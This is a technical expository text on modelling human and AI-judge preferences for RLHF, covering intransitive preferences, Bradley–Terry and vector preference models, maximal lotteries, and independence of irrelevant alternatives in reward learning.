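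The drawback of giving each pair its own probability is that comparisons of one pair don't help predict the result for another. Even if annotators compare A with B and B with C a million times each, the pair model still allows any probability from 0 to 1 that A beats C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that probability by adding the two log-odds. There are 4,950 pairs among just 100 responses, and a language model can write far more than 100, so a usable model needs some structure that links the pairs.

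A network that reads both responses together supplies such structure through the way it generalises. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. The output depends on which response comes first, even if developers shuffle the order in training, and the number of network runs needed to compare $K$ responses with each other grows as $K^2$. Taking half the difference between the outputs for the two orders gives a score that changes sign when the responses are swapped, but comparing 100 responses this way takes 9,900 runs.

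### What a circle does to Bradley–Terry scores

In the earlier circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal if annotators compare each pair equally often. To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_A$ to zero, which gives

$$\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \sigma(s_A - s_C) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.$$

The equations for B and C have the same form. Equal scores solve all three because $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, and no other scores do because the loss is strictly convex once the constant shared by all scores is fixed. The average loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, compared with 0.611 for the pair model.

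If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores separate, with A first, C second and B third, and a gap of 0.36 between each score and the next. The fitted model correctly predicts that A usually beats B (probability 0.67), but it wrongly predicts that A usually beats C and that C usually beats B (0.59 each). In fact, C usually beats A and B usually beats C. The ranking comes from how often each pair was compared, since the preferences are symmetric across the three responses.

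### Splitting the log-odds into scores and a circular part

Preferences can have an overall order and some circularity at the same time. If annotators compare every pair of $n$ responses, the log-odds split into two parts:

$$\ell_{ab} = (s_a - s_b) + c_{ab}, \qquad s_a = \frac1n\sum_b \ell_{ab}.$$

Here $\ell_{aa} = 0$, and $c_{ab}$ is the circular remainder. The scores sum to zero because $\ell_{ab}$ and $\ell_{ba}$ cancel. Therefore $\sum_b c_{ab} = 0$ for every response $a$, so no response has a net advantage in the remainder. Also, $\sum_{a,b} c_{ab}(t_a - t_b) = 0$ for any scores $t$, so the remainder is orthogonal to every table of score differences. This is the only split with that property, and the scores are the least-squares fit to the log-odds.

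This split into a score part and a circular part is the HodgeRank decomposition. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, attribute it to Jiang and colleagues (2011) and use it for comparisons with numerical outcomes, but the algebra is the same for log-odds. For $n$ responses, the score part has $n-1$ free parameters and the circular part has $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, which is also the number of independent loop conditions that Bradley–Terry imposes. With ten responses, the two parts have 9 and 36 free parameters.

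For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. The log-odds for each pair are 0.847, and the scores are 0.565, 0 and −0.565. The score differences are 0.565 for A over B, 0.565 for B over C and 1.130 for A over C. Subtracting these from the log-odds leaves 0.282, 0.282 and −0.282, which form a flow of equal strength from A to B to C and back to A, even though the preferences themselves still rank the responses A, B, C.

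A circular part makes preferences run in a circle only if it is large enough. If the scores of A, B and C fall in steps of $\alpha$ and the circular part has strength $\beta$, the log-odds of A over C are $2\alpha - \beta$, so C beats A only when $\beta > 2\alpha$. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, therefore warn that a nonzero circular part makes intransitive preferences likely but not certain.

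With four or more responses, the data also cannot determine which triangle the circularity belongs to. A flow around B, C and D gives the same log-odds as a flow around A, B and C, plus one around A, C and D, minus one around A, B and D, because the links to A cancel. Ten responses form 120 triangles, but the circular part has only 36 free numbers. Singh and Davidov choose the explanation with the fewest triangles. They acknowledge that this choice rests on an assumption that generally cannot be tested directly from the data. Sometimes more than one explanation has the fewest triangles.

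### Replacing the score with a vector

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, $v_a = (u_a, w_a)$, and the log-odds are

$$\ell_{ab} = u_a w_b - w_a u_b.$$

This product is the signed area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. Swapping the responses reverses its sign, which is why it is called skew-symmetric. The vectors $v_a = (s_a, 1)$ give $\ell_{ab} = s_a - s_b$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of equal length at angles of 0°, 120° and 240° give preferences that run in a circle. If their length is 0.989, each response beats the next with probability 0.7.

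The full model uses $k$ such planes and adds up their areas. In matrix form, this is $\ell_{ab} = v_a^\top J v_b$, where $J$ has a block $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$ for each plane. With enough planes, the model can reproduce any table of log-odds. One way to do this is to use one plane for each response. In plane $l$, let $u_a = 1$ if $a = l$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_a = \tfrac12\ell_{la}$. The areas for $a$ and $b$ then add up to $\tfrac12\ell_{ab} - \tfrac12\ell_{ba} = \ell_{ab}$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that half as many planes as responses are enough when the number of responses is even.

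A model that can reproduce any table cannot predict a missing pair, so prediction requires keeping the number of planes small. With one plane, ten responses have 17 free numbers, compared with 9 for Bradley–Terry and 45 for the unrestricted pair model. Suppose A, B and C form the circle above, and annotators prefer both A and B to a fourth response D with probability 0.7. With one plane, the circle forces $v_C = -v_A - v_B$, so the log-odds of C over D must be −1.69, and C beats D with probability 0.155. With two planes, C could beat D with any probability. Annotators would have to compare C with D to show which of the two models is right.

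Different sets of vectors can give the same log-odds. In one plane, any linear map with determinant 1 preserves signed areas, so predictions stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together, or stretch one axis and shrink the other by the same factor. Shearing the plane also leaves predictions unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to every Bradley–Terry score is a shear, since it moves $(s_a, 1)$ to $(s_a + c, 1)$. With several planes, the matrices $M$ that preserve the log-odds are those satisfying $M^\top J M = J$, and some of them mix coordinates from different planes. If the vectors span the whole space, no other change to them preserves every log-odds.

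Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may capture aspects such as helpfulness, correctness and style. The pairwise data alone do not support these labels, because mixing two planes can leave every prediction unchanged. Their implementation rescales each vector to length one, which rules out most of the mixing when there are enough responses. But the planes it identifies then depend on the rescaling rule as well as the comparisons.

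### How well the vector model works

In the implementation, one small layer on top of a language model computes a response's vector, and another uses the prompt to compute a weight for each plane. Training uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, with the weighted areas in place of the score difference. Comparing $K$ responses takes only $K$ runs of the language model, plus products between vectors, which take little compute.

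Zhang and colleagues first tested the vector model on artificial circles built from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses that formed a circle when the criterion changed between pairs, for example A over B on honesty, B over C on helpfulness and C over A on honesty. The four resulting datasets had between 216 and 363 examples. The vector model predicted every preference correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in such a circle right, so 66.7% is the most any single-score model could score. This shows that the vector model can learn circles, but because the researchers constructed them, it isn't evidence that annotators have circular preferences.

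They also trained both models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley–Terry to 82.3% for the best of four vector sizes. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%, and Bradley–Terry was still slightly ahead on reasoning. RewardBench uses isolated pairs with one correct answer each, so a single score can rank every pair correctly. The gains must therefore come from how the larger output layer learns or generalises, not from circular preferences in the test.

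The results are mixed when the models are used to train a language model. The table below shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds of training with Zhang and colleagues' own method. In this benchmark, GPT-4-turbo judges each answer against a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Preference model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
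|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2 | 42.2 | 2,151 |
| Vector model, 2B | 48.3 | 37.7 | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1,969 |
| Vector model, 8B | 41.5 | 39.0 | 3,249 |

The vector model has the higher raw win rate at both sizes but the lower length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues think it may favor comprehensive answers more, but the figures are equally consistent with its having learned to reward length.

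### The cause of a circle

The salient-feature model of Bower and Balzano (2020) can also produce circles. In this model, people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair. Suppose three responses have the feature values A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2), and only the feature with the largest difference counts. A beats B on the first feature, B beats C on the second, and C beats A on the third, each by 2 points. With a weight of 0.42 per point, each of these wins has a probability of about 0.7. If researchers know the features and the rule for which ones stand out, a varied enough set of comparisons identifies the weights, and the model can then predict preferences for pairs nobody has compared. The vector model instead learns its coordinates from the data, but they are harder to interpret.

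A circle can also arise when no individual has circular preferences. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups with these rankings:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Suppose three equally sized groups of people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. Groups 1 and 3 then prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If everyone follows their ranking exactly, a randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same is true for B over C and C over A. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences run in a circle although every voter has a consistent ranking.

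Now suppose there are no groups, and every annotator picks one of three criteria at random for each comparison. The criteria rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. The pair probabilities are again 2/3, so the log-odds still identify the circle, but no number of unlabelled comparisons can distinguish this population from the three groups.

The two populations give different patterns of answers if the same person judges all three pairs. Members of the groups never give circular answers, while annotators who pick a criterion at random do so with probability $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$. Ordinary pairwise records lose this information when they omit who made each judgement. The cause matters in practice because a chatbot that could recognise the three groups could give each person their favourite response, but there are no groups to recognise if the circle comes from shifting criteria.

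### Choosing a policy when no response is best

In a circle, any fixed response loses to some other response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a solution by Munos and colleagues called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy $\pi^*$, meaning a probability distribution over responses, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*,\,b\sim\pi}\big[p(a\succ b)\big] \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

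This policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the annotator prefers wins. If there are finitely many responses, the minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Because the game treats both players alike, neither can force a win rate above one half. Social choice theorists call this policy a maximal lottery.

In the circle where every probability is 0.7, the policy gives each response a third of the time. It beats any single response with probability $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$. The shares are unequal when the probabilities in the circle differ. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. These probabilities exceed one half by margins of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and each response's share is proportional to the margin in the comparison between the other two. The policy produces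 A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7.

If some response beats every other response by majority, the policy always produces it. With the five voters in the earlier example, the policy would always choose blue, although red has the highest Bradley–Terry score.

The pair probabilities determine this policy, so developers don't need to know what caused the circle, but they still have to decide what counts as winning. Zhang and colleagues average the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, so large majorities count for more. In the uneven example, this changes the shares of A, B and C from 14%, 29% and 57% to 12%, 25% and 64%.

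### How common circles are

When each pair among three responses has only one label, a circle in the labels is weak evidence of circular preferences. If annotators flip a coin for every pair, the labels form a circle a quarter of the time. Even under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, three independent labels form a circle 15% of the time. Researchers therefore have to compare the observed rate of circles with the rate that noise alone would produce.

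Several studies have counted circles in AI judges' preferences. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, asked three models to compare long answers to questions. Among triples whose first two judgements left a circle possible, they found circles in 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, where coin flips would give 50%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally less transitive when the models being compared were closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes two explanations for circles. Judges may fail to notice small differences, which would fit both of these patterns, or their criteria may conflict, as in the example of shifting criteria above.

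*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found negligible intransitivity when AI judges assessed each response separately, compared with when they ranked pairs. This held even for separate-assessment methods that could have produced circles. Some of the circularity may therefore come from comparing two texts side by side.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared models' choices with noise more carefully. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items, in four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. To simulate noise around a single ordering, they fitted an increasing curve that maps the difference between two items' Borda counts to the probability of choosing one over the other. They then measured how far the choices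 violated strong stochastic transitivity.

The violations were larger than in the simulations, even when the researchers kept the prompt wording and the order of the items fixed. The average excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.09 in probability, depending on the model and the items. Some violations were circles. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the rule can also fail without a circle, for example if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7, but A beats C with probability 0.6 when the rule requires at least 0.7. None of the items were AI responses, so the results may not carry over to preference data.

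Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to several hidden orderings within each model, and a mixture of orderings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ordering. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate such a mixture from correlated noise. Their results also suggest that hidden orderings do not fully explain the violations, since Gemma 4 31B violated the rule on all four sets of items, but its fitted mixture had only one ordering on three of them.

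These measurements all concern AI judges. For human choice, Singh and Davidov cite experiments going back to Tversky (1969) that found circular preferences, and later work that disputes how common they are. Preference datasets with only two responses per prompt cannot show how often people's preferences among AI responses are circular.

Whether a richer model is worthwhile depends on how common circles are, how strong they are, and how much data there is. By a standard large-sample approximation, each freely estimated parameter adds about $1/(2N)$ to the expected loss on new data, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. For three responses, the pair model has one more parameter than Bradley–Terry. If each response in a circle beats the next with probability 0.7, that parameter lowers the loss by 0.082 per comparison, which outweighs the added loss after a handful of comparisons. If the probability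 is 0.55, the gain is only 0.005, and it takes about 100 comparisons of the same three responses to offset the added loss. Developers rarely collect that many for one prompt, so weak circles are only worth modelling if they follow patterns that a network can learn across prompts.

Some developers remove circles from the data instead. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form circles contradicting a trusted reward model, then trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The paper reports that the resulting labels had 93% agreement with human judgement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This suggests that much of what the pipeline removes is error. But where a circle reflected a real preference, the cleaned data no longer contain it, so a richer model trained on them could not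 recover it.

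## Do pairwise comparisons test independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every set that contains both. Testing this directly requires choices from at least two such sets. Pairwise comparisons provide only one, the pair itself, so they can't show how adding a third response affects the choice between the two. They can sometimes refute IIA indirectly, but they can't confirm it.

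### What pairs can refute

Suppose annotators obey IIA for every set drawn from A, B and C, and no choice probability is zero. The odds in each pair then equal the ratio of the same two responses' probabilities in the full set, so

$$O(A,B)\,O(B,C)\,O(C,A) = \frac{P(A\mid ABC)}{P(B\mid ABC)}\cdot\frac{P(B\mid ABC)}{P(C\mid ABC)}\cdot\frac{P(C\mid ABC)}{P(A\mid ABC)} = 1.$$

This is the odds test again. If the pair probabilities fail it, no three-way choice can satisfy IIA. For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. Under IIA, the first two preferences would make A's share of a three-way choice 49/9 ≈ 5.4 times C's share, but the third would make it 7/3 ≈ 2.3 times. Chawla and colleagues collected pairwise choices from language models and rejected an even broader hypothesis, that the choices reflect any single ordering combined with independent,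 identically distributed noise.

Passing the test does not establish that IIA holds. For any pair probabilities that pass, one population could have them and make three-way choices according to the Luce formula, while another has the same pair probabilities but different three-way probabilities, which violate IIA. Any given set of pairwise records has the same probability in both populations, so a statistical test that uses only such records will reject IIA equally often in both, however many comparisons it includes.

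The number of IIA conditions that pairs cannot test grows quickly with the number of responses. A set of $k$ responses has $k-1$ free choice probabilities, so $m$ sets whose sizes add up to $d$ have $d - m$. The Luce model has only $n - 1$ free scores for $n$ responses, so IIA imposes $d - m - n + 1$ independent conditions, as long as the sets connect all the responses. For three responses, the pairs give one condition, and adding the three-way choice brings the total to three. For ten responses, IIA imposes 4,088 conditions across all possible sets, and pairs can test 36 of them.

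Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, study how much data a test needs. They point out that if some set never appears in the data, no test can beat a random guess in the worst case, because the violation may occur only in that set. When every set does appear, the required number of choices depends on $\delta$, the distance between the true probabilities and the nearest ones that obey IIA. For all pairs among $n$ options, it grows at least in proportion to $n/\delta^2$. For all subsets, it grows at least as fast as

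$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2},$$

which is exponential in $n$. A test restricted to pairs may therefore be affordable, but it only tests whether the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues give an example of a large violation that pairwise comparisons don't reveal. A chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet by responding "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half the annotators love dogs and half love cats. Neither group minds whether the chatbot says "cat" or "feline", so annotators split evenly on every pair.

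All three odds are 1, so the pair probabilities pass the odds test, and a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits them perfectly. If annotators choose from all three responses, the Luce model with these scores predicts that each response gets a third of the choices. But the dog lovers still choose "dog", and the cat lovers split evenly between the other two words, so the actual shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" over "cat" therefore rise from 1 in the pair to 2 in the full set.

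Economists illustrate this problem with an older example in which commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its color. The Luce model predicts that the share of drivers falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although no driver has a reason to switch. Seshadri and Ugander trace reports of IIA violations back at least to Gérard Debreu's review of Luce's 1959 book.

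In the pet example, the difference in log-odds between the pair and the full set would reach two standard errors with about 80 choices from each. Smaller violations need far more data. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0 and 0, the Luce model gives A a share of 0.576 in a three-way choice. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise of equal variance can match the same pair probabilities exactly, but it gives A a share of 0.596. Detecting that difference would take roughly 7,000 choices from each set. Seshadri and Ugander recount that Luce's rough calculation also suggested that a test of this kind needs thousands of observations. They add that economists have proposed formal tests since 1977, but that in later simulations these tests often rejected IIA on data generated to obey it and often failed to reject it on data generated to violate it.

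### What pairs imply about a three-way choice

Pairwise comparisons place some limits on a three-way choice if annotators follow a random utility model, in which the distribution of utilities doesn't depend on which responses are offered. An annotator who picks A from A, B and C would also have picked A from A and B, so adding a response can't raise another response's share. A's share of the three-way choice, $P_A$, is therefore at most the smaller of its two pair probabilities, and the same holds for B and C.

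These limits are also the only ones. To see why, let $q_{XY}$ be the probability that an annotator ranks $X$ first and $Y$ last. With three responses, the first and last places determine the whole ranking. An annotator prefers A to B either by ranking A first or by ranking C first and B last, so

$$p(A\succ B) = P_A + q_{CB}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q_{CB} = p(A\succ B) - P_A.$$

The other five rankings have formulas of the same kind. The six resulting numbers add up to 1 whenever the three shares do. They then form a valid distribution over rankings if none is negative, which is true exactly when no share exceeds either of its pair probabilities.

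In the pet example every pair probability is 1/2, so the shares can take any values between 0 and 1/2 that add up to 1. "Feline" has a share of 0 if half the annotators rank the responses dog, feline, cat and the other half rank them cat, feline, dog. It wins half its comparisons against each rival but is nobody's favourite. The limits are tighter for the pair probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.5. A's share lies between 0.462 and 0.731, and the shares of B and C each lie between 0 and 0.269.

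As the number of responses grows, the Luce model's predictions diverge further from the limits set by pairwise comparisons. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among 100 responses. The Luce model predicts that they would choose each response from the full set 1% of the time. But a particular response's share could be 50%, if half the annotators rank it first and the other half rank it last, or 0, if none rank it first.

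Cyclic pairwise preferences restrict a three-way choice more. If each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability, then under random utility no response's share of the three-way choice can exceed 1/3, so all three shares must equal 1/3. If the probability is 0.7, no share can exceed 0.3, so the shares can't add up to 1. No random utility model can produce that cycle, so pairwise comparisons can refute random utility as well as IIA.

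The limits assume that adding a response never makes another more attractive, but there is evidence against this from other settings. Seshadri and Ugander mention asymmetric dominance, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option draws people to the original. If a response's score can depend on which other responses are offered, pairwise choices don't limit the three-way choice.

### When annotators choose from more than two responses

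Xu and colleagues used IIA to explain how RLHF can go wrong. Their model has two types of annotator and two types of response. Each annotator likes one type of response and is indifferent between responses of the same type. In their main example, 60% of annotators prefer type 1.

Suppose annotators see two responses of type 1 and one of type 2. The 60% who prefer type 1 divide evenly between its two responses, so the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Fitting the Luce model gives type 2 the higher score, by $\log(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. If the annotators instead saw pairs with one response of each type, they would choose type 1 with probability 0.6, and type 1 would get the higher score, by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The order of the scores therefore depends on how many responses of each type the annotators saw.

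This reversal can't happen if the noise in annotators' utilities is independent and identically distributed across responses. Suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$, and $b$ wins with some draw of the noise. If $a$ and $b$ exchange their noise terms, $a$ wins instead. Each draw that $b$ wins therefore has an equally likely counterpart that $a$ wins, so $a$ wins at least as often as $b$. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that choices from larger sets rank the responses by score, as pairs do, when the noise has a log-concave density, such as a normal or Gumbel density. Thurstone's model with equal variances can therefore violate IIA without reversing any ranking. The reversal in the two-type model arises because an annotator who likes one response of a type also likes the others, so the rewards are correlated.

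Xu and colleagues also work out when the reversal occurs if a language model writes the responses on offer. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that it writes type 1, and let annotators choose from $K$ responses. Sets that contain only one type reveal nothing about which type annotators prefer. In the remaining sets, the average share of type 1 is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

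With equal scores for both types, the Luce model predicts that annotators choose type 1 with probability $F(\zeta)$ in these sets. If they choose it less often than that, raising the score of type 2 improves the fit. Type 2 therefore gets the higher fitted score whenever the fraction of annotators who prefer type 1 is below $F(\zeta)$.

Suppose the language model writes type 1 80% of the time. With four responses, $F(0.8) = 0.3904/0.5888 \approx 0.663$. A majority of 60% is below this threshold, so the minority's type gets the higher fitted score. The scores differ by about 0.30, which implies that 57% of annotators would choose type 2 over type 1 in a pair, when only 40% would. With three responses, the threshold is exactly 0.6 and the two scores are equal. For pairs, $F(\zeta)$ is 1/2 for every $\zeta$, so the majority's type always gets the higher fitted score.

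In simulations with these numbers, RLHF and DPO both produced language models that consistently wrote the majority's type after training on pairs and the minority's type after training on larger sets. The switch was this complete partly because, in Xu and colleagues' training setup, the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same size while the reward term grows with the amount of data, so the penalty eventually has no effect. With the usual RLHF objective and a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$, a score gap of 0.30 would still move the share of type 1 in the wrong direction, but only from 80% to 75%.

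Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether this works depends on what annotators record. In the example with two type 1 responses and one type 2 response, if annotators pick only a favourite and developers record that it beat each of the others, a given type 1 response beats the type 2 response in 30% of judgements and loses to it in 40%, so the fitted scores still favour type 2. If annotators instead rank all three responses and developers split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, each type 1 response beats the type 2 response in 60% of rankings, so the fitted scores favour type 1.

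### The reward-model test

Xu and colleagues tested their argument on a real reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer concisely, and GPT-4 gave more detail. To simulate annotators, they asked GPT-4 to choose its favourite response, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question 70% of the time.

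One training set contained 800 pairs, each with a response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other contained 800 sets of four, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats. This is itself a violation of IIA. If the concise response wins 30% of the time against one detailed response, IIA implies that it should win only 12.5% of the time against three. (The paper's own illustration starts from a probability of 2/5 and claims that IIA would raise it to 2/3, but the rule would lower it to 2/11.)

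On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs scored the preferred response higher about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on sets of four did so less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher. The two-type model predicts this because the three GPT-4 responses in a set split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

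The experiment shows that the effect can persist when a real network is trained, but its design makes the effect likely. Three of the four responses in each set came from GPT-4, so the theory predicts a reversal for any majority smaller than 75%. The annotators were simulated, and the test used only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with others.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests the choices of open-weight and frontier language models against six axioms of rational choice, and finds that IIA is the weakest of the six across all the models. Those choices are between economic options, not responses to prompts. For human annotators, the case against IIA still rests mainly on examples such as "cat" and "feline" and on experiments from other areas of choice.

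### How the same assumption can fail with pairs

Inclusive learning, another method that Xu and colleagues examine, can go wrong even if annotators only see pairs. It is meant to train a language model that reflects the diversity of people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer type 1, the model should write type 1 about 60% of the time. The method scores a response by its log-probability under the language model.

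Suppose there are 10 possible responses of type 1 and $m$ of type 2. Annotators prefer type 1 in 60% of mixed pairs, so the trained model must write each response of type 1 with 1.5 times the probability of each response of type 2. The total probability of type 1 is then

$$\frac{10\times 1.5}{10\times 1.5 + m} = \frac{15}{15+m}.$$

If $m = 10$, this is 60%, as intended. If $m = 100$, it is only 13%, and it approaches zero as $m$ grows. The model matches the pair probabilities exactly for every $m$. The error comes from using scores learned from pairs to describe a choice from all possible responses, where each additional phrasing of the same answer takes probability from the other responses.

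DPO avoids this problem because its score is the log-ratio between the trained model and a reference model. If the reference model writes type 1 responses 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes them $1.2/1.4 \approx 86\%$ of the time, however many type 2 responses exist. When there are more ways to phrase an answer, the reference model gives each one a smaller probability, so their total probability stays the same.

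Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, a method that trains the language model to give the preferred response a higher probability by some margin. They argue that both methods would favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible phrasings than one that takes ten. The prediction is plausible, but they did not test it on real language models.

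### Near-copies in pairwise data

Xu and colleagues considered the problem minor for the most common form of RLHF, which trains a reward model on pairs. However, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) later proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of a response can substantially change the rewards that a standard model learns from pairs, even if the new data represent the population's preferences perfectly.

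In the earlier example of five voters, adding a slightly worse copy of blue put blue ahead of red. Copies that voters can't tell apart from the original can do the same. If voters choose at random between identical options, adding three such copies gives blue 13.5 points and red 13. The copies change how often blue and red face each kind of rival.

The problem occurs only when the pooled preferences fail the odds test. If they pass, the fitted scores reproduce every pair probability, and adding copies has no effect except through any penalty on large scores. Pairs pass the test in the two-type model, which is why Xu and colleagues found no reversal there.

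Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. A response's weight is the fraction of the space of possible responses that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. They prove that near-copies have little effect on this weighted fit if annotators give similar rewards to similar responses. In the colour example, the four blues would share the weight of a single colour and red would stay ahead of blue, so the result would be stable but the majority's favourite still wouldn't win.

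Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the method with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but adding near-copies put art first. The weighted model's averages barely changed. They say that the case study doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so neatly into topics. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas each response in the case study appeared in only one comparison.

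### Does RLHF assume IIA or violate it?

Xu and colleagues claim that RLHF assumes IIA, whereas *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* claims that RLHF violates it. Both claims are correct because they use "IIA" for different properties, as an appendix to the second paper explains.

Luce's IIA, the property discussed so far, describes choosers. The economist Kenneth Arrow's IIA describes a rule that combines people's preferences into a collective one, and requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats the reward model as a voting rule that turns annotators' comparisons into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has judged. Luce's IIA is then an assumption about the people who provide the comparisons, and Arrow's is a possible requirement for the rule.

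In the colour example, if the data only compare red with blue, the Bradley–Terry fit puts blue ahead by $\log(3/2) \approx 0.41$. If the data also include green, with every pair compared equally often, the fit puts red ahead by 0.31. Both fitted models satisfy Luce's IIA, since each predicts the same odds of red over blue in any set. But the fitting procedure violates Arrow's IIA, because the order of red and blue depends on the comparisons with green.

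The violation can also occur with a fixed set of colours. If the two voters who rank the colours red, green, blue move green to last place, blue now gets 8 points and red 7. The order of red and blue reverses, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

Developers can check for this second kind of violation with pairwise data alone, by fitting the model with and without comparisons that involve a third response. If all the pair probabilities pass the odds test, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of one being preferred to the other, and comparisons with other responses can't change it. Developers still couldn't tell from the same data whether Luce's IIA holds.

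### Maximal lotteries and a third option

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no deterministic voting rule can satisfy his IIA, avoid having a dictator, and always respect a unanimous preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes a rule that involves chance, the maximal lottery, which appeared earlier as the solution to Nash learning from human feedback. The paper relies on a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who extended Arrow's conditions to preferences between lotteries. Under some assumptions about those preferences, only one rule satisfies the extended conditions and treats all voters alike, and it ranks the maximal lottery first.

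Luce's IIA requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to stay the same when a third option is added. Maximal lotteries violate this condition, although they satisfy a version of Arrow's IIA. If a majority prefers A to B, the maximal lottery over those two always picks A. If C is then added, and majorities of the same size prefer B to C and C to A, the lottery picks each option a third of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Luce's IIA but violates that version of Arrow's.

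The paper compares the two approaches by training one copy of Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google, with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which approximates a maximal lottery. The prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, and each training set contains 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a simulated population.

| Simulated population | Result of RLHF | Result of SPO |
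|---|---|---|
| Five voters, red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Same voters, with green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three voters whose majorities form a circle | Always one colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

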